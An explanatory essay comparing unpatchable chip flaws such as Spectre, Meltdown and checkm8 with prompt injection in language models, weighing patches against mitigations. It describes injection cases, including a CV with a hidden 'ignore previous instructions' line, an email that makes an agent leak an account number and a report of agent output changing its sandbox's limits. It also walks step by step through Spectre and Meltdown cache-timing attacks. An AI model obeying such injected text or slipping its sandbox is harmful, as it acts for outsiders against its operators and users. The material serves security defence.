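# Unpatchable hardware flaws such as Spectre and checkm8 as analogies for flaws in trained AI models

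## What can and cannot be changed in a chip or a model after release

An unpatchable hardware flaw is a fault in a chip that the manufacturer cannot remove after the chip leaves the factory. One well-known example is Spectre, a family of weaknesses in how most modern processors run programs, which researchers disclosed in January 2018. Another is the fault in the start-up code of several generations of iPhone that the 2019 exploit checkm8 uses. In both cases, no update can rewrite the part of the chip where the fault lies, so engineers have had to contain it by changing other parts of the system.

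Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also have faults that are hard to correct. A model asked to summarise a document may instead follow instructions hidden in it. The developer cannot fix this by deleting the responsible line from the model, because no such line exists. Hardware flaws are therefore a natural analogy for flaws in trained models. How good the analogy is depends first on which parts of a chip, and which parts of a model, anyone can still change after release.

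### The layers of a processor

A chip's circuits, the transistors and wiring that carry out a program's instructions, cannot be changed after manufacture. A manufacturer that finds a fault in them can correct the design and produce a new revision of the chip, called a "stepping", but only people who buy the new revision get the correction.

Some code is just as permanent, including the boot ROM, which is the first code a device runs. The manufacturer writes it into the chip during fabrication. According to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, the processor runs the boot ROM as soon as someone switches the phone on. The boot ROM uses an Apple cryptographic key stored in it to check that Apple signed the next program, a loader named iBoot, and iBoot then checks the core of the operating system before starting it. Every later check depends on the boot ROM, and nothing checks the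 boot ROM itself. Because the code is permanent, an intruder cannot rewrite it, but the manufacturer cannot correct a mistake in it either. MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* reported that no software update can fix a recently published boot ROM flaw in two generations of iPhone chip, and that the affected phones will always be vulnerable. Apple's later chips, from the A14 on, do not have the flaw.

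Processors for personal computers and servers also have a layer that is easier to change, called microcode. It is a set of low-level instructions inside the processor, and an update loaded at start-up can override part of it. According to *Microcode updates*, from the documentation of the open-source firmware project coreboot, a processor core starts with the microcode in its internal read-only memory. This default version often contains bugs, so the start-up software replaces it as soon as possible. Intel's processors have accepted such updates since the Pentium Pro. The earlier Pentium did not, although a microcode update could have fixed its well-known division error, the FDIV bug. Under Intel's current guides for firmware writers, coreboot reports, a processor without an update is running outside its specification. A restart generally clears the update, as Intel's *microcode update guidance*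 explains, so the firmware or the operating system has to load it again.

Firmware is the start-up software that a computer's manufacturer stores in rewritable memory on the circuit board. On a PC, people usually call it the BIOS. The layers above it are the operating system and the applications, which their developers update routinely.

| Layer | What it does | Who can change it after sale |
|---|---|---|
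| Applications | The programs people use | Their developers, through ordinary updates |
| Operating system | Runs programs and keeps them apart | Its developers, through ordinary updates |
| Firmware | Prepares the machine at start-up | The computer's manufacturer, if the owner installs the update |
| Microcode | Controls how the processor carries out some instructions | The chipmaker, in part, through an update loaded at each start |
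| Boot ROM | Runs first and checks what follows | Nobody; a correction needs a new chip |
| Circuits | Carry out the instructions | Nobody; a correction needs a new chip |

Not every device has all six in this form. The boot ROM matters most in discussions of phones, and updatable microcode in discussions of PC and server processors.

### Errata, mitigations and patches

Chipmakers routinely sell chips with known faults, which they list as errata. An erratum is a documented departure from a chip's published specification. Chipmakers leave most errata unfixed. In July 2026, Intel (2026) listed 37 for its Core Series 3 laptop processors and marked 36 of them "No Fix", meaning it has no plans to fix them. AMD (2025) lists 45 for some of its EPYC 9005 server processors and plans no fix for 42.

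Those proportions sound worse than they are, because many of the entries are minor, such as a performance counter that gives slightly wrong counts. Others are more serious. For example, one unfixed fault on Intel's list can hang the machine when the processor is colder than 5°C and a supply voltage is low, and Intel has identified no workaround. Anyone designing hardware or software for a given stepping must assume that every chip has every listed erratum.

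That assumption is often enough. Erratum 1502 in AMD's guide describes a timer that may keep counting for up to 1.6 microseconds after software turns it off. AMD plans no fix and advises software to wait 1.7 microseconds before reading the timer. The fault remains, but it does not affect programs that wait.

Waiting is a mitigation, meaning a measure that makes a flaw harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. A patch is a change delivered after release that removes the flaw itself. A fault in AMD's "Zen 5" processors, which the company disclosed in October 2025, received both a mitigation and a patch within a few weeks.

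The fault affected RDSEED, an instruction that supplies a program with an unpredictable number, for example to make a cryptographic key. RDSEED also sets a flag that indicates whether the request succeeded, and the program is supposed to try again if it failed. According to AMD's security bulletin, the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction returned zero far more often than chance would explain, with the flag set to success. A program that relied on the flag would therefore use a predictable zero as a random number. An engineer at Meta noticed the excess zeros, according to Linux Journal's *AMD Confirms Zen 5 RNG Flaw*, and the flaw became public on the Linux mailing list before AMD had received a confidential report.

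The developers of Linux had no means of repairing the instruction, so they hid it. Software finds out what a processor can do by reading a list of features that the processor supplies. The change by Price (2025), in *x86/CPU/AMD*, which Linux's maintainers accepted on 28 October, works in two steps:

- At start-up, Linux compares the processor's microcode version with the earliest version known to contain AMD's correction.
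- If the microcode is older than that, Linux strikes RDSEED off the feature list and records a warning that the instruction is broken.

A program that checks the list then finds no RDSEED and gets its random numbers elsewhere. This is a mitigation, because the faulty instruction is still in the processor. It is also rather blunt, because it hides the 64-bit form of RDSEED, which works correctly. AMD also suggested less drastic alternatives, in which software uses only the 64-bit form or treats every zero as a failure and tries again.

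AMD patched the flaw with new microcode. It dated the release for EPYC 9005 server processors 28 October, the day of the Linux change, and sent out corrected firmware packages for most other affected products between 10 November and 26 December. On a server with the new microcode, Linux leaves RDSEED on the list and programs can use it again. AMD calls the update both a "patch" and a "mitigation" in its bulletin, but by the definitions above it is a patch, since it corrects the instruction's behaviour. The update does not change the circuits, so the fault returns if a machine starts without it.

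The update does not reach every machine. AMD sends its firmware packages to computer manufacturers, each manufacturer has to build an update for its own models, and the owner has to install it. When developers of FreeBSD, another operating system, discussed the same fault, one noted that not all users update their firmware regularly and not all manufacturers had distributed the fix. The developer thought the issue was still worth attention in the operating system, even though a patch already existed.

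### The layers of a language model

A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, one piece at a time. Its predictions depend on its weights, which are numbers set during training. *System Card* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's technical report on its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes the usual two stages of training. Anthropic first trained the model on a large mix of internet text, other datasets and text from other models, then trained it further to be an assistant that behaves according to values Anthropic has written down. Nobody chooses the individual weights, and answering questions does not change them.

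A model's behavior also depends on the prompt, which is all the text it receives before it answers. The prompt normally combines standing instructions from the service's operator (the "system prompt"), the user's request and any documents the request involves. The operator can change the system prompt by editing a page of text, and this can have a measurable effect. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on its own chat site, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests, both in single exchanges and in longer conversations.

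Filters are a further layer. These separate programs, often models themselves, check the main model's inputs or outputs and can block an exchange or send it elsewhere. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described how filters on Claude Fable 5, released to the public in June 2026, send certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older, less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, available to a small group of approved users, is the same underlying model with some of these safeguards lifted. Anthropic states that their successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also have identical weights. A vetted biologist therefore gets an answer in cases where the public gets a refusal, because of differences entirely outside the weights. Anthropic can also adjust the filters without changing the model. It reports that Fable 5.1's filters wrongly block fewer requests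 than Fable 5's did at launch.

The outermost layer is the software that acts on the model's output. In a simple chatbot, it only displays the text. In an agent, it may send an email, run a program or change a record when the output includes an instruction to do so. Whoever builds this software decides which of those actions are possible.

Who can change a layer depends on how the developer released the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, so the provider can replace it for all users. This is far simpler than delivering AMD's microcode updates, which manufacturers have to repackage and owners have to install. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people already have.

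| Layer | Who can change it in a hosted model | Who can change it in an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding software | Whoever builds the application | Whoever builds the application |
| Filters | The provider, for everyone at once; application builders can add their own | Whoever runs the copy, who can also leave them out |
| Prompt | The provider, the application builder and the user, each for a part | Whoever runs the copy, and any users they serve |
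| Weights | The provider, by training further and replacing the model | Anyone, in their own copy; the developer, only in new releases |

The table leaves out people who write the documents that a model reads. They also add text to the prompt, often without the people who run the system knowing.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text in material a model processes that the model follows as if its operator had written it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system in which the operator instructs a model to score whether a CV meets a job's requirements. One candidate hides text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, it has followed an instruction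 from an outsider with no access to the system.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a company trains a homework tutor to give hints and refuse finished answers. A pupil tries one wording after another until the tutor writes out the whole solution. The pupil is getting round the rules, whereas the recruiter with the doctored CV has done nothing unusual and is deceived by the attack.

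David C discusses defences against prompt injection at several layers. Developers can change the model's weights by training it to give an operator's instructions priority over apparent instructions in a document. They can also mark the CV as outside material in the prompt, or put a filter in front of the model to detect suspicious text. All of these are mitigations in the sense used for RDSEED, and David C doubts that a true patch will ever exist, because a model makes no inherent distinction between instructions and data. He puts more trust in the surrounding software, where ordinary code can limit what happens after an injection succeeds. He likes the idea that a model reading material from some party should have no more privileges than that party. Under this rule, the recruitment system's model could not send interview invitations while reading a candidate's CV, because candidates cannot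 send them.

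## Four meanings of "unpatchable"

If nobody can ever patch prompt injection, as David C suspects, it has something in common with a flaw in a chip that no update can remove. But engineers call flaws "unpatchable" for several reasons, and the reason determines what the owner of a flawed product can still do. In hardware, the word has four main meanings:

- Unwritable: nobody can change the part that contains the fault.
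- Narrowly writable: the manufacturer can change the part only through a small layer, such as microcode, which may not cover the fault.
- Indispensable: somebody could switch the faulty feature off, but the product depends on it.
- Out of reach: a working repair exists, but nobody can ensure that it gets to the copies in use.

### Testing the meanings on hardware

A mistake in an iPhone's boot ROM is unwritable, meaning that Apple can't change the faulty code once the phone is made. Apple can still update everything that runs after the boot ROM. The division error in Intel's Pentium was also unwritable, but only because the chip was released shortly before Intel's processors supported microcode updates.

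A fault can be easy to repair on one machine and permanent on another. AMD's RDSEED fault was writable in the narrow sense, since new microcode was enough to correct it, but the fix is out of reach on a computer whose manufacturer never passed the update on. The faulty instruction was not indispensable, because programs could do without it once Linux hid it.

Spectre is the best-known flaw in an indispensable feature. It arises from speculative execution, in which a processor runs instructions on a guess and discards the results if the guess was wrong. Designers used to consider wrong guesses harmless because their results were discarded. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* (2020) explains that Spectre showed an attacker can extract those results anyway. A processor that never speculated would not leak in this way, but it would be much slower.

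Spectre is also unwritable. Ahmad (2020) points out in *Real time Detection of Spectre and Meltdown Attacks Using Machine Learning* that removing the design flaw requires changing the hardware. The software measures that contain it slow the machine considerably. Designers of a new chip can change the circuits, but they still want the speed that speculation provides. *A New Doctrine for Hardware Security* concluded that it was rational for processor makers to leave Spectre unfixed, even though security as a whole suffered.

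Redesigning a product can remove even an indispensable flaw. *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, a 2024 essay by the security researcher Bruce Schneier, gives an example from the American telephone network. In the 1960s, AT&T's switches took their commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600 Hz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a toy whistle from a cereal box made the right sound. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but it could not stop callers from playing them, because the line had to carry sound. A new system that sent commands over a separate channel solved the problem and became standard in the 1980s.

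### The missing boundary between data and instructions

David C starts from SQL injection, a similar weakness in websites. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases. Suppose an online shop looks up orders by inserting whatever name a customer types into an SQL command. If a customer types a name followed by a command to delete all orders, the database may look up the name and then delete the orders.

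Developers know how to prevent this. In a "parameterised query", the shop sends the database a command with a blank in it and sends the customer's text separately. The database uses the text only to fill the blank, so nothing the customer types can become a command. Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at (2025), describes the same remedy for programs that start other programs. Developers should be safe if they pass outside text as a separate parameter instead of pasting it into a full command line, which may let outsiders run their own commands.

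David C argues that this works because a database already handles commands and data differently. It runs commands, and it stores data or uses it in a query. A parameterised query only enforces that difference.

A language model has no such difference to enforce. It receives the recruiter's instructions and the candidate's CV as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts the next token from all of them. A label that marks the CV as data is also text in that sequence, so it makes an attack less likely to work but not impossible. David C therefore thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way developers can mitigate SQL injection.

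David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy" instead, a security term for a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so developers can only make attacks less likely and limit the damage they do. He advises against using a model at all where the remaining risk is too high.

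SQL injection remained common for years despite a known fix, the parameterised query. Researchers described the flaw in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites relied on SQL and few had protected themselves. It became rare only after a decade of breaches led to safer defaults. David C fears a similar wave of breaches as developers build generative AI into most applications, this time without an equivalent of the parameterised query.

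### How permanent the flaw is

David C's argument is about models as developers build them now. So is *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan, posted on Schneier on Security in January 2026. They imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and then tells the worker to ignore previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. A worker would refuse, but a language model may comply. The essay argues that AI companies can block a particular trick once they know about it, but that no general safeguard is possible with today's models because new tricks are endless. It defines prompt injection broadly, and some of its examples are really jailbreaks, such as wrapping a forbidden request in a fictional story.

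Schneier and Raghavan call the problem "unsolvable" at one point, but elsewhere they say nobody knows whether a model could be immune while commands and outside text share a channel. Their evidence better supports the second, weaker claim. They also say scientists have not established how much of the problem is inherent in language models and how much comes from training. They attribute models' overconfidence to choices that developers made in training.

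Attempts to prove that the flaw is permanent leave a similar gap. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that transformers, the design behind current language models, cannot be guaranteed to resist manipulation by outsiders. But the proof applies only to transformers "absent architectural separation", and *ASIDE* (2025) already proposes such a separation for instructions and data. The proof is therefore a reason to change the design, as AT&T did, but it does not show that every possible language model has the flaw.

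Many specialists are nevertheless pessimistic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of prompt injection attacks, reports broad agreement that the problem is "only containable". According to Slashdot, quoting MIT Technology Review, a team told a leading machine-learning conference in 2026 that nobody can make language models fully secure. Team member Charles Ye was more cautious, citing "a real probability" that the problem is fundamentally unsolvable. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software-security organisation OWASP, gave the same reason as David C: models process everything as a single sequence of tokens. Fogel's employer, a security company, has a commercial interest in the problem, but his argument does not depend on that.

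### Which meaning fits a model

The provider of a hosted model can replace its weights, so they are not unwritable. "Out of reach" describes copies of an open-weight model well. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) says that developers cannot mitigate vulnerabilities in open models after release. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which draws on interviews at 28 organisations, raised a similar worry about models that run on customers' own devices. Microsoft was able to suspend its chatbot Tay after users corrupted it, but a company may have no way to withdraw a model it has installed elsewhere.

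In a 2024 essay, Schneier treats the flaw as indispensable. He calls it "a feature, not a bug", because people want a model to change its behaviour in response to the text it reads, and the same ability makes prompt injection possible. But whether a company can do without the feature depends on the product. According to Mint's *Why AI systems may never be secure*, the delivery firm DPD switched off its customer-service chatbot in January 2024 after customers got it to swear. Notion, which makes a note-taking app, could hardly stop its agents from reading, since their job is to read documents and search databases. Within days of the agents' launch, two researchers had used a doctored PDF to make them leak data.

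The most common complaint about models, that nobody knows what would repair them, fits none of the four meanings. A chipmaker may know the correct code but have no way to install it on chips already sold, as with the boot ROM flaw that checkm8 exploits, which is absent from Apple's later chips. The provider of a hosted model can install any weights it likes but doesn't know which ones would remove the flaw.

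This complaint is older than chatbots. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) considered what would happen if the security profession catalogued flaws in machine learning as it does flaws in software. They distinguished flaws in a single trained model from flaws in the method that produced it. Systems that use a flawed method are likely to inherit the flaw, so training another model the same way may not help. Their main example was a weakness in classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into categories. An attacker can alter an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category, and they wrote that a way to prevent such attacks "is not known in principle".

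In *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), Musser, Lohn and colleagues summarised a July 2022 workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials. They wrote that patching a model might not be feasible, or might require expensive retraining that could also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. They expected developers to rely more on mitigations and to leave systems running with known flaws. Chipmakers treat most processor errata the same way, although they usually know much more precisely what each fault does.

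### The comparison with Spectre

Sinha and colleagues, most of whom work at Carnegie Mellon University, directly compare AI flaws with Spectre. Many of the best-known flaws in AI have no known fix, they write, and researchers have made little progress in more than a decade on protecting classifiers from misleading images. Most software flaws can be fixed with a small change to the code, but Spectre is an exception. So is the Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, and which is insecure but too entrenched to replace. In such cases, the industry blocks particular known attacks where it can, makes others harder and relies on several layers of defence. They recommend that security testers treat AI flaws in the same way.

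It also says that AI had an advantage in September 2025 because, unlike the internet, it was not yet locked into insecure designs. Three months later, David C wrote that generative AI was on its way into most applications, so that advantage may not last.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) states the comparison mathematically. It uses a test that researchers devised for Spectre, in which a program passes if everything it leaks with speculation would also leak without it. Dongol applies the test to AI agents by comparing a real agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and safeguards, but whose model never follows instructions in outside text. The real agent passes if any secret an attacker can learn through it would also leak from the imaginary one.

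For example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email, and the agent looks up her account number along the way. The email contains an instruction to open a web address that includes the number. If the agent complies, the website's owner learns the number. The imaginary agent would not have opened the address, so the real one fails.

Programmers can protect code from Spectre with a barrier, which stops the processor from speculating past a given point. Dongol's equivalent is a "fence", ordinary code that removes the agent's ability to open web pages when it reads the email. The model may still try to open the page, but the attempt has no effect. Dongol gives a computer-checked proof that such a fence prevents these leaks whatever the email says. The proof assumes that the fence removes every tool an injected instruction could use and never gives it back, that each instruction triggers a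 single action, and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

Spectre and prompt injection differ in where the barrier has to go. With Spectre, a programmer can place it just before the code that leaks. An injected instruction creates a new leak, which can occur any time after the agent reads it, so the barrier has to be in place by the time the agent first reads outside text. If the agent reads the email, then a secret, and only then raises the barrier, it can follow the injected instruction and send the secret before the barrier is up.

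The proof also covers only an attacker who sees what the agent sends and in what order, but timing can reveal more. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves the exact wording of a reply, and the safeguards block any other message. An injected instruction tells the agent to send her private data. The attacker receives only the approved reply, but it arrives one step early if the private data is identical to it, so an attacker who can time the messages learns whether the two match. This is a side channel, a leak of information through a by-product such as timing, and Spectre attacks typically use one too.

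*Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) instead likens prompt injection to memory corruption, in which an attacker's data overwrites part of a running program and can take control of it. It argues that defenders cannot win without a clear boundary between code and data. This comparison gives more reason to hope for a repair than the Spectre analogy, which emphasizes containing a flaw that will stay, because engineers have since built such boundaries into hardware. David C mentions a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by purpose and enforces the separation.

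### The analogy as an argument

The case for learning from hardware has three premises and a conclusion, each open to an objection:

1. The flaw sits in a part that nobody can repair. Objection: developers can change both the weights and the design of a model, so they may simply not have found the repair yet.
2. Measures around that part can contain the flaw. Objection: an attacker can do harm with the same tools that the agent needs for its work.
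3. Containment has a known price. Objection: nobody can state the price of restricting an agent without knowing what its users want it to do.
4. Hardware practice is therefore a guide to handling flaws in models. Objection: two flaws can be equally permanent and still need different defences.

A weaker version of the first premise is enough for the argument, because a company deciding how to use an agent this year only needs to know that no repair exists yet. Whether a repair is possible matters more to a company that plans to sell an insecure product now and wait for a better model.

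The evidence on the second premise is mixed. Infosecurity Magazine reported Fogel's warning that lists of approved commands have made some attacks easier, because the commands the attacker wanted were already on the list. In other cases, an agent's output changed the limits of the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Dongol's fence avoids the problem with approved commands by removing the tool, but the proof does not cover agents whose model chooses each step as it runs.

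The fence also shows the difficulty with the third premise. The main drawback of containing Spectre is lost speed, which engineers can measure by running the same programs with and without a mitigation. A fenced agent may be just as fast, but if the fence removes its ability to send email, it can no longer answer the message it has just read. Dongol's test does not measure this loss because the imaginary agent has the same fence, so even an agent that can do nothing would pass.

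## How Spectre and Meltdown work, and why later chips removed only one of them

Researchers disclosed Spectre together with Meltdown, which also lets an attacker read secrets through work the processor has discarded. Intel's newer chips no longer have Meltdown, but they still depend on software for protection against Spectre. Anyone who compares a model's flaw with these two has to say which one they mean, because the two have different causes.

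### Caches and guesses

Fetching one value from main memory can take several hundred of the processor's clock cycles, so the processor keeps copies of recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories on the chip. A cache holds data in blocks called lines, typically of 64 or 128 bytes. A program cannot look inside a cache, but it can time a read. If the read is fast, the line was already in the cache, usually because something used it recently.

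*Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) used a known cache-timing technique called Flush+Reload. The spying program shares a line of memory with another program. It removes that line from the cache, lets the other program run for a while, and then times a read of the line. A fast read shows that the other program used it. Researchers had stolen cryptographic keys through cache timing for years, but only by watching what a program actually did.

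Speculative execution is another way to avoid waiting for memory. When a program reaches an "if" whose condition depends on a value still on its way from memory, the processor predicts which path the program will take, using a branch predictor, a circuit that records how recent branches turned out. It saves a copy of its registers, which hold the values it is working on, and continues along the predicted path. If the prediction was right, the program has gained the time it would have spent waiting. If it was wrong, the processor restores the registers and takes the other path, having lost little compared with standing idle. Speculation can run many instructions ahead. On the tablet that Kocher and colleagues used for most of their tests, their attack still worked with 188 extra instructions between the "if" and the line that leaked data.

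Restoring the registers does not restore the cache. Any line that the processor loaded on the wrong path stays there.

### Variant 1: getting past a bounds check

Jann Horn (2018), of Google's security research team Project Zero, found the flaws independently and numbered three variants. Variants 1 and 2 are Spectre, and variant 3 is Meltdown. Variant 1 attacks code like this:

```
if (x < size)
    y = probe[list[x]]
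```

Suppose `list` contains four numbers, so `size` is 4 and the valid positions are 0 to 3. The value of `x` comes from outside the program. The first line is a bounds check, which stops an attacker from asking for position 9 and reading memory beyond the list. In this example, that position holds a secret digit, 7. `probe` is a second list with ten entries, numbered 0 to 9, each on its own cache line. The attacker can read `probe` but not the secret.

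1. The attacker calls the code several times with valid positions, such as 0, 2 and 3. The condition is true every time, so the predictor will guess "true" next time.
2. The attacker clears `size` and all ten entries of `probe` from the cache.
3. The attacker calls the code with `x` set to 9. The processor has to fetch `size` from main memory before it can make the comparison. Meanwhile it guesses "true" and starts on the second line. It reads position 9, gets the 7, and uses it to read entry 7 of `probe`, which brings that entry into the cache.
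4. The value of `size` arrives. Since 9 is not less than 4, the processor discards the result of the second line.
5. The attacker times a read of each entry of `probe`. Nine reads are slow and the read of entry 7 is fast, so the secret is 7.

The program never outputs the secret, and its bounds check is correct. But the attacker can still read the memory past the end of the array by setting `x` to 10, then 11, and so on.

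The published demonstration by Kocher and colleagues works the same way with larger numbers. Its list has 16 entries, its probe has 256 (one for each possible byte value), and it makes five training calls for every attacking call. Unoptimised, it read about 10,000 bytes per second. They also describe a version for attackers who cannot read the probe. After the attacking call, the attacker calls the code again with a valid position and times the whole call. If the number at that position equals the secret, the probe entry is already in the cache and the call tends to be faster.

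Another demonstration ran in JavaScript, the language of web pages, and read private memory of the Chrome browser process running it. Chrome's developers had made its clock imprecise to discourage timing attacks, so Kocher and colleagues started a second thread that only counted down and used the count as a clock.

Variant 1 works only if the program under attack contains suitable code. Horn had not found any in the core of Linux that an attacker could exploit, so he supplied his own through eBPF, which lets ordinary users give the system small programs to run. Linux checks these programs for safety first, but the check does not cover what happens during a wrong guess. From an ordinary user account on an Intel server chip, Horn read the operating system's memory at about 2,000 bytes per second. On one AMD chip, the attack worked only when a setting that is off by default was turned on.

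### Variant 2: steering a jump

An "if" has two possible outcomes, but an indirect branch can have many. It jumps to an address that the program looks up as it runs, such as the address of a function chosen from a table. If the address has not yet arrived from memory, the processor guesses it from a record of where earlier jumps went. Programs that take turns on the same processor core can share this record, so an attacker's jumps can affect the processor's guesses for someone else's program.

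The attacker first looks for a "gadget", a snippet of the victim's existing code that would read a secret and then touch a cache line that depends on it. The attacker's own program then jumps repeatedly to the gadget's address. Each program has its own memory, so the attacker's program may have something different at that address, or nothing at all, but only the address itself affects the processor's later guess. When the victim reaches its indirect branch, the processor guesses the gadget's address and starts running the gadget. It discards the work once the true address arrives, but the attacker can still read the trace in the cache as before.

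The record is also imprecise. On the Intel chip that Horn examined, one predictor used only the lowest 31 bits of a jump's address and combined some of those bits, so two jumps in unrelated programs could share an entry.

Variant 2 gives an attacker more choice than variant 1, because the gadget can be anywhere in the code the victim can execute. Kocher and colleagues found a two-instruction gadget in a library that comes with Windows 8 and Windows 10, and used it to read the memory of a test program that held a secret key. Horn used variant 2 to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind cloud companies rent out. With administrator rights inside the virtual machine, he read the memory of the real machine's operating system at about 1,500 bytes per second. The attack worked against one version of that system, and took 10 to 30 minutes to prepare on a machine with 64 GiB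 of memory.

### Meltdown: a permission check that comes too late

In the Spectre attacks above, the processor reads the secret while running code that has permission to read it. In a Meltdown attack, the attacker's own program reads memory that the processor should prevent it from reading.

That memory belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2018, operating systems usually included the kernel's memory in every program's address space, the range of addresses the program can refer to. This made switching between a program and the kernel quick. The range also included most or all of the machine's physical memory, because the kernel needs access to it. A permission bit on each page of memory kept ordinary programs out. If a program tried to read a kernel page, the processor raised an exception, which normally ends the program.

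*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that, on the Intel chips in the study, a forbidden read could pass its data to the next instructions before the processor acted on the failed permission check. Modern processors execute instructions out of order, starting each one as soon as its inputs are ready. They commit the results in the program's original order, and only then act on an exception such as a failed permission check.

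Suppose the forbidden byte is a 7. The attacker's next instruction uses it to read entry 7 of a probe list. The processor then raises the exception and discards both results, but entry 7 stays in the cache. The attacker's program catches the exception and times how long each entry takes to read. The attack needs no gadget in anyone else's program.

Meltdown was also fast. Lipp and colleagues read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with 0.02 per cent of the bytes wrong, on a chip with a feature that suppresses the exception. They reached 123 kilobytes per second when they caught the exception instead. They recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser and read data belonging to other containers (separate software environments that share one kernel).

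The three original publications covered these processors:

| Attack | Intel | AMD | ARM-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant 1 | Worked on Ivy Bridge, Haswell and Skylake chips | Worked on Ryzen, FX and PRO chips | Worked on phone chips |
| Variant 2 | Worked mainly on Haswell; some tests succeeded on Skylake | No demonstration | No separate demonstration |
| Meltdown | Worked on nine models, two of them in commercial clouds | Failed | Failed |

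Meltdown failed on the AMD and ARM chips, but they did run instructions past an illegal memory access, and Lipp and colleagues thought a faster version of their attack might succeed. A table in iiab.live's copy of the Wikipedia article *Transient execution CPU vulnerability* later listed AMD's Zen 2 processors as unaffected.

### A broken rule and a harmful design

Meltdown bypassed a rule that the designers meant to enforce. The permission bit specifies exactly which pages an ordinary program may read, and chipmakers recommended relying on it. The affected processors checked the bit correctly, but they let other instructions use the data before the check took effect. A new chip can enforce the same rule sooner.

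Lipp and colleagues considered several ways to prevent Meltdown in hardware. Turning off out-of-order execution would work, but they called the effect on performance "devastating". Making every read wait for its permission check would also be slow. They preferred to reserve the upper half of the address space for the kernel and the lower half for programs. The processor could then recognise a forbidden read from the address alone, and they expected the loss of speed to be minimal. The AMD results also suggest that preventing Meltdown doesn't require giving up out-of-order execution, since those chips use it and did not leak kernel memory.

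Variant 1 doesn't break any of the processor's rules. In the example, the secret is in the program's own memory, which the program is allowed to read. The programmer set the limit of four entries, and in machine code that limit is an ordinary comparison followed by a jump, just like an "if" that decides whether a customer gets free delivery. Unless someone marks the comparisons that protect secrets, the processor has to treat all comparisons alike.

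Hu, He and Lee make a similar distinction in a survey of hardware defences that shares the short title *SoK* with the prompt injection survey mentioned earlier. They divide each attack into six steps, including one that authorises access to the secret and one that performs the access. The attacks work because the access happens before the authorisation is complete. The late authorisation is the processor's permission check in Meltdown and the program's "if" in variant 1.

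Intel had documented the processor behaviour that variant 1 exploits. Horn quotes Intel manuals which explain that a processor can load data before it has resolved earlier branches, and that data may enter the cache even though the program never properly accessed it. *Spectre is here to stay* (Mcilroy, Sevcik and colleagues, 2019), a study by Google engineers who worked on Chrome's JavaScript engine, argues that such flaws "are not processor bugs". It calls them fundamental design flaws because the chips do not depart from their specifications, and by that reasoning variant 1 is not an erratum.

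Mcilroy and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why the problem is so fundamental. They describe a computer as two linked systems. One is the machine that a program is supposed to see, with its registers and memory. The other is the real machine, which also has hidden state such as the contents of its caches. Many hidden states correspond to the same visible state, so a correct processor may be in any of them. But an optimisation usually makes the processor run faster in some hidden states than in others. If a program can affect the hidden state and has a clock, it can store information there and read it back by timing later steps, even if the chip has no mistakes.

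Kocher and colleagues point out that a compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions, could easily add a barrier that stops speculation after every conditional branch, but that this would severely reduce performance. Adding barriers only to security-critical routines would slow the program less but would not be enough, because the attack can use other code in the same program. Keeping speculative reads out of the cache until the processor had confirmed its guess would not be enough either. For instance, a multiplication on the wrongly guessed path can keep the multiplier busy and delay the next multiplication by an amount that depends on the secret.

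Some designs may restrict speculation without slowing the chip as much as removing it would. Hu, He and Lee compare 20 proposals for hardware defences and for ways to reduce the slowdown they cause. Some of these delay only the instructions that could leak a secret. The proposals weaken the claim that a chip must either be vulnerable to Spectre or be slow, but a trade-off remains, because a processor that delays fewer instructions generally also blocks fewer kinds of leak.

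Variant 2 falls between the other two. No rule prevented one program's jumps from influencing the processor's predictions for another, but a chipmaker can add one by keeping each program's prediction records separate. The processor can then still predict jumps within each program.

### What later chips fixed

Intel's plans reflected these differences. In March 2018, its chief executive announced that redesigned chips would protect against variants 2 and 3 through "partitioning", beginning with the server processors code-named Cascade Lake (statement reprinted in TechPowerUp, 2018). Software would continue to address variant 1.

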